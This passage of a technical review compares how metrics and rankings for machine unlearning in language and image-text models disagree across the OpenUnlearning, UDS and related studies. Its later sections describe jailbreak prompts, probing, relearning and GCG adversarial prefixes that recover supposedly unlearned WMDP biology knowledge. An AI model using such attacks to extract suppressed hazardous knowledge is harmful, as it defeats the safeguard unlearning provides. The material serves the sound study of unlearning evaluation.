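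The memorization scores are enough to reverse the ranking without membership inference. Ordering the methods by how close they come to 0.31 puts SimNPO first, UNDIAL second, RMU third and GradDiff last. This order has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking that includes privacy. Most of the reversal therefore comes from changing the ideal result from "as little knowledge as possible" to "the same as the retrained model". The privacy score matters mainly because it is the only one of the three that uses the retrained model as its ideal.

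Each ranking is valid for a different aim. GradDiff is a reasonable choice for removing hazardous knowledge if its utility of 0.79 is acceptable, but it is the worst of the eight for deleting data for privacy reasons.

### Membership inference against UDS

Lee and colleagues, who devised the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), ranked the same eight methods on TOFU with the same base model to see what changes when the privacy score also covers knowledge inside the network. Their original ranking uses the harmonic mean of memorization, membership inference and utility. The new ranking replaces membership inference, the privacy score, with the harmonic mean of membership inference and UDS.

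| Method | Membership inference | Place | UDS | Place | Total without UDS | Total with UDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.952 | 1 | 0.816 | 2 | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| NPO | 0.875 | 2 | 0.619 | 6 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| SimNPO | 0.816 | 3 | 0.739 | 3 | 0.733 | 0.722 |
| GradDiff | 0.789 | 4 | 0.515 | 7 | 0.686 | 0.637 |
| IdkDPO | 0.757 | 5 | 0.686 | 4 | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| RMU | 0.711 | 6 | 0.667 | 5 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
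| UNDIAL | 0.091 | 7 | 0.871 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| IdkNLL | 0.000 | 8 | 0.251 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

UNDIAL ranks seventh by membership inference and first by UDS. The rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.24 across the eight methods, but it rises to 0.61 without UNDIAL.

UNDIAL ranks first with a UDS of 0.871, but that score is a poor reason to choose the model, because its unlearning probably didn't succeed. Its total of 0.088 is too low for membership inference to be the only problem. The reciprocals of the three parts add up to 3/0.088, or about 34, and membership inference accounts for only 11 of that. The remaining 23 comes from memorization and utility, so at least one of them is below 0.09. If utility is that low, the model is badly damaged, and UDS can't distinguish such damage from complete forgetting. If memorization is that low, the model can still reproduce most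 of the answers that UDS counts as largely erased.

Adding UDS to the total score swaps only NPO and SimNPO in the ranking. NPO leads SimNPO by 0.019 without UDS and trails it by 0.012 with UDS, because NPO's privacy component falls from 0.875 to 0.73 while SimNPO's falls only from 0.816 to 0.78. UNDIAL stays seventh because the harmonic mean keeps its total close to its worst score.

Lee and colleagues say that the swap applies to two particular models and doesn't establish which algorithm is better. Their caution is justified, because they had chosen the best version of each method using the total without UDS. When they chose again with UDS included, NPO's learning rate went from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and its UDS rose by 0.199 to about 0.82, higher than SimNPO's 0.739. NPO may therefore have fallen to third place only because nobody had tuned it for the new score.

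### One method, two privacy scores

AltPO has a privacy score of 0.06 in the OpenUnlearning ranking and 0.952 in the UDS ranking. NPO's score goes from 0.06 to 0.875, and GradDiff's from 0.003 to 0.789. Both papers use the same four membership inference attacks, compare the results with a retrained model and take the harmonic mean. Small variations between runs can't explain such large differences alone.

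The most likely explanation is that the teams chose each method's settings, such as the learning rate, differently. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials per method and kept the model with the best harmonic mean of memorization and utility. Lee and colleagues trained 18 models for most methods, and their selection score also included membership inference.

An example with three settings of one method shows how much this can matter. The strong setting uses AltPO's scores from the OpenUnlearning table, and the other two are invented.

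| Setting | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Memorization and utility | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Strong | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Tuning the method on memorization and utility selects the strong setting, which gets 0.15 in a final ranking that also includes privacy. Tuning the same method on all three selects the light setting, which gets 0.60 in that ranking and would beat SimNPO's winning 0.53.

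In the OpenUnlearning ranking, over-unlearning raised a model's tuning score but lowered its final score. This probably helped SimNPO, because its chosen version happened to stop near the retrained model's memorization score, while tuning pushed AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO well past it.

Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the tuning because their privacy scores require a retrained model and matching unseen text, which developers usually lack. They accept tuning on the forget set, which would normally count as training on the test data, because the aim is to forget exactly those examples.

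The OpenUnlearning ranking therefore estimates what a developer would get from each method when tuning without a retrained model, while the UDS ranking is closer to the best result each method can reach when a retrained model guides the tuning. AltPO looks poor in the first ranking and excellent in the second, and both results could be right.

Selection doesn't explain every difference between the papers. UNDIAL's privacy score is 0.48 in the OpenUnlearning ranking but 0.091 in the UDS ranking, even though only Lee and colleagues rewarded privacy when selecting models. The range of settings may be the reason. Dorna and colleagues tried reducing the scores of unwanted tokens by 3, 10 or 30, while Lee and colleagues always used 10. If 3 or 30 works much better, Lee and colleagues couldn't have found that with any selection rule, because none of their 18 models used those values.

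The two teams use nearly the same three-part total, but the rank correlation between their results is about −0.1. To compare the rankings, a reader needs to know the formula for the final score, which settings each team tried, and which score each team used to choose the best settings.

### When a lower score stops being better

The learning rate can also determine whether a low score indicates successful forgetting. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied this in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and then used six methods to make it forget 100 of them. A retrained model learned only the other 900. With three learning rates and three base models from the LLaVA family, they produced 234 unlearned models.

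Forget accuracy is the share of the 100 questions that a model still answers correctly, and retain accuracy is the same for questions it should keep. Khan and colleagues measure the distance from the retrained model as

*D* = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|

The retrained models answered 77% to 85% of the forget set correctly, because they could often work out the answer from the picture or from related questions. A model that gets far fewer right has unlearned too much.

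The next table compares two rankings of the six methods on the LLaVA-1.5 model, one by lowest forget accuracy and one by lowest *D*. Agreement is the share of method pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. FT-Retain continues training on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Agreement, MMBench | Agreement, ScienceQA | Closest to the retrained model |
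|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +0.87 | +0.96 | SalUn on MMBench; SalUn and random-label tied on ScienceQA |
| 0.00003 | not given | not given | GradDiff |
| 0.0001 | −1.00 | −0.87 | FT-Retain |

At the lowest learning rate, the two rankings are nearly the same. At the highest, they are exact opposites on MMBench, so the method that seems to forget most is the furthest from the retrained model. Random-label training had the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate on both benchmarks, so it would always rank first if only this score were reported. At the highest learning rate, its *D* on MMBench was 1.49, compared with 1.77 for a model that got every question wrong.

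The reversal happens because strong updates ruin the model. Khan and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its retain accuracy is below 70%, and 64 of the 234 models were. Among the other 170, lower forget accuracy generally went with a smaller *D* (a correlation of 0.47). Among the collapsed models, it went with a larger *D*, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Across all 234 models, the correlation was −0.51, which would wrongly suggest that lower forget accuracy always goes with a larger *D*.

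The scores also conflict when the unlearned models are compared with the original model. By *D*, 132 (78%) of the 170 models that had not collapsed were closer to the retrained model than the original was, so unlearning seems to have helped. By the distance between internal activations, 159 (94%) of the 170 were further from the retrained model than the original was, so doing nothing would usually have been better by that measure.

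The activation result is less damning than it sounds, partly because any change to a model tends to move its activations, even one unrelated to the forget set. Khan and colleagues also retrained only one model for each pairing of base model and benchmark, so they can't say how far apart two equally good retrained models would be. They used the same seed as for the original, which may have made the original look closer to the retrained model than it should.

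Their test of reordered options gives more direct evidence that knowledge remained. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on questions with the options in several orders, so that it had to learn the answers instead of the letters. After unlearning on ScienceQA, the models answered 25% of the questions they had seemed to forget correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect was not general.

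The study's first version, *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), made broader claims from less evidence. It compared 36 LLaVA-1.5 models and found that five common metrics fell into two opposing groups. One group contained forget accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference, and the other contained two measures of distance from the retrained model. The paper proposed a weighted score that combined all five metrics and argued that using images as well as text made them disagree more.

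The current version doesn't repeat the claim about images or propose a combined score. Khan and colleagues now describe even *D* as a choice about what matters, because it weights forgetting and retention equally and ignores the model's internals. They now claim that rankings depend on how strongly the experimenter updates the model, which criterion is used, and whether the test works at all. They still find that membership inference doesn't reliably track *D*. In one setting, the retrained model was easier to identify by this test than the original (0.19 against 0.01), so a "lower is better" rule would have ranked the original as more thoroughly unlearned.

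### Target, sensitivity and noise

Two scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders because they are meant to measure different things, because one responds to a difference that the other misses, or because the gap between the methods is too small to measure. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

GradDiff and SimNPO change places in the OpenUnlearning tables because the two total scores measure different things, so more questions or more careful measurement wouldn't make the rankings agree. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because GradDiff would need a privacy score of about 0.29, roughly a hundred times its actual score, to match SimNPO in the ranking that includes privacy. The simplest way to check what a score measures is to rank the retrained model as if it were another method. If it doesn't come first, the score measures something other than resemblance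 to the retrained model, and the evaluator has to decide whether the application needs that.

Scores with the same target can still give different results when they differ in sensitivity. Membership inference and UDS both use the retrained model as their reference. Lee and colleagues found that every version of IdkNLL scored about 0 on all four membership inference tests, while UDS ranged from 0.039 to 0.253. Membership inference had already reached its lowest value, so it could not help a developer choose between the versions.

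A faulty scoring rule can reduce sensitivity in the same way. Some software leaves the answer options out of the question and accepts any reply that contains the right letter. Khan and colleagues tried this rule on a model with no fine-tuning, which scored 0.87 for the right letter and 0.84 for a wrong one. The rule also shrank the gap between the original and retrained models from 0.18 to 0.04 on MMBench, and to slightly below zero on ScienceQA. With the options included, this rule and two stricter ones ranked 20 models almost identically. The problem therefore came from combining a loose rule with questions that lacked options, and it would have been easy to mistake for a real disagreement between metrics.

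Errors made before scoring can remove the difference altogether. MMBench contains 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions, because it repeats each question with the options in different orders. Splitting the rows at random puts about half of the forget-set questions in the retain set too, so the model is trained on the same questions it is being trained to forget. Khan and colleagues also deliberately introduced two plausible mistakes into their training code. Correct training raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on unseen questions. Training for only one pass reduced this advantage to 2 points, and computing the loss over the whole text instead of just the answer removed it. Both runs finished without an error message, and any later ranking of unlearning methods would have compared how well they removed something the model had never learned.

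Noise is the main concern when methods have similar scores. On MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about fictional people, the original model got 18.9% of the forget set right and the retrained model got 6.2%. Any method that at least partly works and doesn't overshoot will score between these two figures. With 100 questions, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies is 4 to 5 points, so this range is less than three standard errors wide. Khan and colleagues excluded the benchmark from their main comparison because they could not use forget accuracy to rank methods on it.

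First place in the OpenUnlearning ranking that includes privacy is also uncertain. SimNPO leads RMU by 0.53 to 0.52, and a rise of 0.02 in RMU's privacy score would put RMU first. The table has only one model per method, and Lanyon and colleagues found large differences between training seeds for some methods on the same kind of model. The ranking supports the conclusion that GradDiff does much worse than SimNPO on privacy, but not that SimNPO is better than RMU.

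Repeating the experiment with new seeds is the most direct way to recognise noise, because a reversal due to chance will often disappear. The swap between NPO and SimNPO in the UDS ranking is worth testing this way. It could reflect knowledge in the hidden states that the output-based tests missed, but it is based on small gaps between single models. Running several seeds of each method, with both retuned for the new total, would show whether SimNPO still ranks second.

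## Checking whether the score itself can be trusted

When two forgetting metrics rank different methods first, researchers can't tell from the unlearned models which metric is right, because nobody knows how much each model has forgotten. They therefore test the metrics separately, either by changing a model in a known way and checking how the score changes, or by building models whose knowledge they control from the start.

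### Scores before and after an attack

Wang and colleagues took the first approach with five simple scores: ROUGE-L, exact memorization, extraction strength, perplexity (which rises as the model assigns the true answer a lower probability) and the distance between the original and unlearned models' predictions. They left out scores that need a retrained model, a hand-written question set or an LLM judge.

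They scored a set of unlearned models, attacked them in four ways and scored them again. One attack used jailbreak prompts. Another, probing, used a newly trained linear output layer to read answers from the middle layers. Relearning trained each model on the forget set for one more pass, and token noising replaced 5% of the tokens in the reference text.

Wang and colleagues expected scores to change under attack, so they required only a linear relationship between the scores before and after. If every model's score changed from *x* to 0.2 + 0.5*x*, the correlation would be 1 and the models would keep their order. If some scores rose sharply while others did not change, the correlation would fall, suggesting that the original scores had reflected surface behaviour.

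The experiment tested four methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and training on "I don't know" answers) on two models (Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B) and TOFU's three forget-set sizes, so each correlation is based on 24 combinations. Relearning disturbed the scores most. Extraction strength was the most robust metric under both relearning and probing, while ROUGE-L was the least robust under relearning. Under probing, perplexity's correlation turned negative for text outside the forget set. Jailbreaks and noise had less effect, and extraction strength, exact memorization and perplexity were about equally robust to them.

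The test assumes that an attack changes the model's behaviour without changing its knowledge. Relearning teaches the model the forgotten facts again, so Wang and colleagues give more weight to jailbreaks and probing. But they trained the probe's output layer on all of TOFU, including the forget set, so probing may have supplied some of the facts too. A score could also pass without measuring knowledge if it mainly reflected fluency and the attacks did not affect fluency.

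After choosing extraction strength as their metric, Wang and colleagues used it to compare methods at equal utility. They blended each unlearned model's weights with the original's until the blend kept about 90% or 95% of the original's extraction strength on data outside the forget set, then compared the extraction strength that remained on the forget set. Even then, the winner depended on how the answers were worded. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, GradDiff ranked first of six methods on the original answers but fourth on paraphrases. Dorna and colleagues also object that extraction strength alone can't detect over-unlearning or gibberish on the forget set.

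### Sixty models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues added a more basic requirement, faithfulness, which means a metric should separate models that learned the facts from models that never did. They trained 30 models of each kind from Llama-3.2-1B. All 60 learned the part of TOFU outside the 10% forget set, and the rest of their training data varied.

| Models that learned the target facts | Models that did not |
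|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing further |
| The same facts in paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the invented authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

Dorna and colleagues trained models on each of the six datasets at five learning rates and saved each model after five and ten passes. The wrong answers and celebrity biographies make the test harder, because a metric that responds only to the style of the training text will confuse the two groups of models. Faithfulness is the AUC for separating the two groups using the metric, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

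The second requirement is robustness. If a metric indicates that a model has forgotten, compression or brief retraining shouldn't overturn that result too easily. Dorna and colleagues tested this on about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. They compressed some to 4 bits and trained others on the forget set for one pass. With higher scores meaning more knowledge, the formulas are

compression robustness = min(score before / score after, 1)

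relearning robustness = min(retrained model's gain / unlearned model's gain, 1)

The compression formula in their paper has the fraction upside down. This looks like a misprint, because the formula as printed would reward recovered knowledge. Lee and colleagues, who later repeated the test, give the formula in the form above.

The relearning formula accounts for what any model would learn from a pass over the forget set. If the retrained model gains 0.1 and the unlearned one gains 0.4, the result is 0.25, which suggests that the unlearned model was recovering knowledge the metric had missed.

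Dorna and colleagues excluded any model that lost more than 20% of its utility, since nobody would deploy it. They also excluded models whose score on the metric still put them among those with the knowledge, using the cut-off that best separates the two groups of 30. For compression, they used only models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where compression is most likely to undo the changes.

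| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE on a paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
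| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Robustness is the harmonic mean of the compression and relearning scores, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. Robustness means little without faithfulness, because a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust.

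Extraction strength has the best overall score but is not the most faithful metric. The truth ratio is the most faithful, meaning it separates the two groups best, but after one pass over the forget set it rises much faster in unlearned models than in the retrained one. Membership inference also separates the groups well, with faithfulness between 0.81 and 0.93, but its robustness is only 0.48 to 0.57. This low robustness is consistent with the PrivLeak results on MUSE, where compressing models to 4 bits changed the result from apparent over-unlearning to almost no unlearning.

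The second filter makes the robustness scores hard to compare, because each metric is scored on its own set of models. If a metric's cut-off is strict, its set may include only models that have lost most of the knowledge and so have little to recover.

Low robustness also may not be the metric's fault. Suppose NPO hides a fact so well that the model never states it, but one pass of training brings it back. The low ROUGE score before that training was accurate, because the answer had disappeared from the replies. For a company whose users see only replies, that may be what matters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric's failings are hard to separate from the method's, and they average over several methods to reduce the problem.

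### A retest with another formula

Lee and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 20 metrics, including their own UDS. They objected that Dorna and colleagues' formulas penalise only rising scores. Compression can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the original formula gives that drop full marks. Their replacements penalise movement in either direction:

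compression robustness = 1 − |after − before| / (|after| + |before|)

relearning robustness = 1 − |*u* − *r*| / (|*u*| + |*r*|)

where *u* and *r* are the unlearned and retrained models' gains.

| Change in the score | Original formula | Symmetric formula |
|---|---|---|
| Compression raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Compression lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Relearning adds 0.4 to the unlearned model and 0.1 to the retrained one | 1/4 | 2/5 |
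| Relearning adds 0.05 to the unlearned model and 0.1 to the retrained one | 1 | 2/3 |

The symmetric version penalizes falling scores more and recovered knowledge less. The next table compares overall scores from the two studies and gives the components for the retest.

| Metric | Overall, original test | Overall, retest | Faithfulness, retest | Robustness, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | not tested | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.932 |
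| Logit lens | not tested | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.757 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.750 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.66 | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.668 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.542 | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.456 | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| ROUGE on a paraphrased answer | 0.72 | 0.209 | 0.832 | 0.119 |
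| CKA | not tested | 0.051 | 0.648 | 0.026 |

Extraction strength ranks first in both studies among the 12 metrics they share, but much of the remaining order changes. The truth ratio falls from joint third to ninth and paraphrased ROUGE from joint fifth to last, while LOSS climbs from eleventh to sixth. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.4.

The new formula can't account for all of this. LOSS scored 0.48 for compression in the original test and 0.935 in the retest. If the 0.48 is an average over models, switching formulas could raise it to 0.65 at most. The choice of models probably explains much of the rest. Lee and colleagues used 150 unlearned models and mention no restriction to the lowest learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to change the weights more, and larger changes are more likely to survive compression.

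The fall in the ROUGE scores is also puzzling. Lee and colleagues attribute it to unlearned models recovering far faster than the retrained model learns. But their formula is more lenient than the original in that case, so it can't have lowered those scores. A metric's rank therefore depends on the models tested as well as the formula, just as an unlearning method's rank does.

UDS leads on both faithfulness and robustness, but its designers also chose the new formulas and ran the retest. It also has more information, since it needs the original and retrained models, whereas extraction strength needs only the unlearned model and the text. Computing UDS takes only about 19 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model and three minutes for an eight-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a high UDS could replace repeated testing after compression and relearning, but that is premature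 because all the evidence comes from one benchmark.

A metric that does well in these tests can also be wrong about individual models. A UDS cut-off of 0.77 best separates the two groups of 30. In Lee and colleagues' own comparison of eight methods, only the AltPO and UNDIAL models exceed it, and UNDIAL's unlearning probably failed. The logit lens, which ranks second in the retest, gave the wrong result on their "historical fiction" example.

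### What the sixty models leave out

The 30 models trained on the target facts have not been through unlearning or any other training to hide them, so faithfulness measures how well a metric detects openly available knowledge. Better metrics are needed for the harder case, in which a model retains an answer but refuses to give it or has learned to rank it below a wrong one. Robustness tests cover some of these models indirectly, but a direct test would need models with deliberately hidden facts and a known way to recover them. Dorna and colleagues expect that harder test models will be necessary as metrics improve.

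The AUC also doesn't measure whether a metric can detect over-unlearning. It is high when the metric scores models without the facts lower than models with them, but a model that avoids the right answer can score lower than both. Exact memorization can have a high AUC and still rank GradDiff far above the retrained model.

Small differences in faithfulness are not a reliable way to rank metrics. With 30 models on each side, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the uncertainty is larger than that because each training run contributes two models. The truth ratio's AUC of 0.947 and UDS's 0.971 are therefore too close to rank with confidence. Exact memorization's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.817 between the two studies, although their groups had the same design.

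Both studies also used a single one-billion-parameter model and facts about invented authors. The test depends on knowing which models saw the facts, and inventing them makes this possible. But the results may not hold for knowledge that a large model absorbed from thousands of documents. Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 of their models, so anyone with a new metric can repeat the test without training new ones.

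### When the test supplies the answer

Researchers also commonly use relearning and adversarial prompts to test unlearned models themselves. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that both tests can give the model the information they appear to find in it.

To check the relearning test, the paper uses Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU. The experimenters trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although the model had not been trained on anything about those authors. GPT-4 wrote all the profiles, so they may share patterns that make the right option easier to guess. A similar rise after training an unlearned model on the retain set therefore doesn't prove that the model had kept the facts it was meant to forget.

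This objection is weaker when the retraining is very brief. The same paper cites an experiment in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions, then 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the forget set, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived unlearning.

The argument about prompts concerns an enhanced version of GCG, the automatic prompt search. In earlier work, a prefix of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Specifying the right option for that many questions takes

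1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers, but this calculation doesn't show whether it does. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others.

A further experiment tries to show that a prefix can carry such information. The experimenters trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven questions to find a prefix. Adding the prefix to questions raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy of Llama from 39.9% to 53.8%. The gain may come from leaked information, but the prefix may also have helped the model use what it already knew. Running the same search on a model that hadn't memorised the test would help distinguish these explanations.

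The evidence about answer formats is stronger. With the enhanced GCG prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when the software compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. After relearning, letter accuracy returned to roughly its original level, but accuracy based on the probability of each option's text did not, especially for NPO.

Even the ranking of RMU and NPO depended on the format. The paper measured the length of the shortest prompt that still produced the right answer, and counted a short prompt as evidence of retained knowledge.

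| What the model had to produce | Result after unlearning |
|---|---|
| The right letter, ahead of the other three | Slightly less success for both methods |
| The right letter, ahead of every other token | Much less success for both |
| The text of the right answer | Less success for RMU on biology and cybersecurity, but often more than the original for NPO |

The paper recommends reporting results in several answer formats and limiting how much information an attacker may add. It also recommends treating memorisation tests as one-sided. If a short prompt still makes the model reproduce a training text, unlearning has failed, but if the test finds no such prompt, the result is inconclusive.

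A limit in bits would be hard to set because nobody knows how efficiently a model uses a prompt. Running the same attack on a retrained model, where one exists, is a better control. Dorna and colleagues' relearning test does this and compares the gains of the unlearned and retrained models. WMDP has no retrained model, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery there came from knowledge the unlearned model still had.

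### The same test on models that read images

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied Dorna and colleagues' test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. The target facts came from MLLMU-Bench, the set of questions about fictional people. Training on six datasets at five learning rates produced 15 models with the facts and 15 without. The table shows seven of the 13 metrics.

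| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.888 |
| Probability | 0.924 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 | 0.986 | 0.766 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.586 | 0.426 | 0.493 |

BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the reference, ranks first and ROUGE-L second. This almost reverses the ranking in the text-only retest, where ROUGE scores took the last three places among the output-based metrics. The truth ratio went from highly faithful but fragile to less faithful but almost perfectly robust. The comparison did not include extraction strength or UDS, the leading metrics on text.

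Part of the high robustness comes from a change in the compression formula. Chen and colleagues first convert each score so that higher means more forgetting, then divide the value after compression by the value before. Suppose compression doubles a model's memorization score from 0.05 to 0.10. The original formula gives 0.05/0.10 = 0.50, but theirs gives 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Metrics that start close to zero, as BLEU often does for free-form answers, will look stable under the new formula almost regardless of how compression changes them.

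The models may also have learned too little for a fair test. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the original model correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the forget set, and the retrained model got 12.5%. The retrained model did slightly better on separate test questions about the same people. Yet the original model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.50, against 0.25 for the retrained model. Training seems to have taught the wording of the answers without enabling the model to recall the facts in other forms.

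If the models learned few of the facts, that would explain why word overlap and probability separate the two groups while fill-in-the-blank accuracy barely does. The low faithfulness of the fill-in-the-blank test may therefore reflect how little the models knew rather than a defect in the test. Robustness would also be easy to achieve, since compression can't bring back a fact the model never learned. Before using a benchmark to judge metrics, an experimenter should check that the original model clearly beats the retrained one on questions that require the facts.
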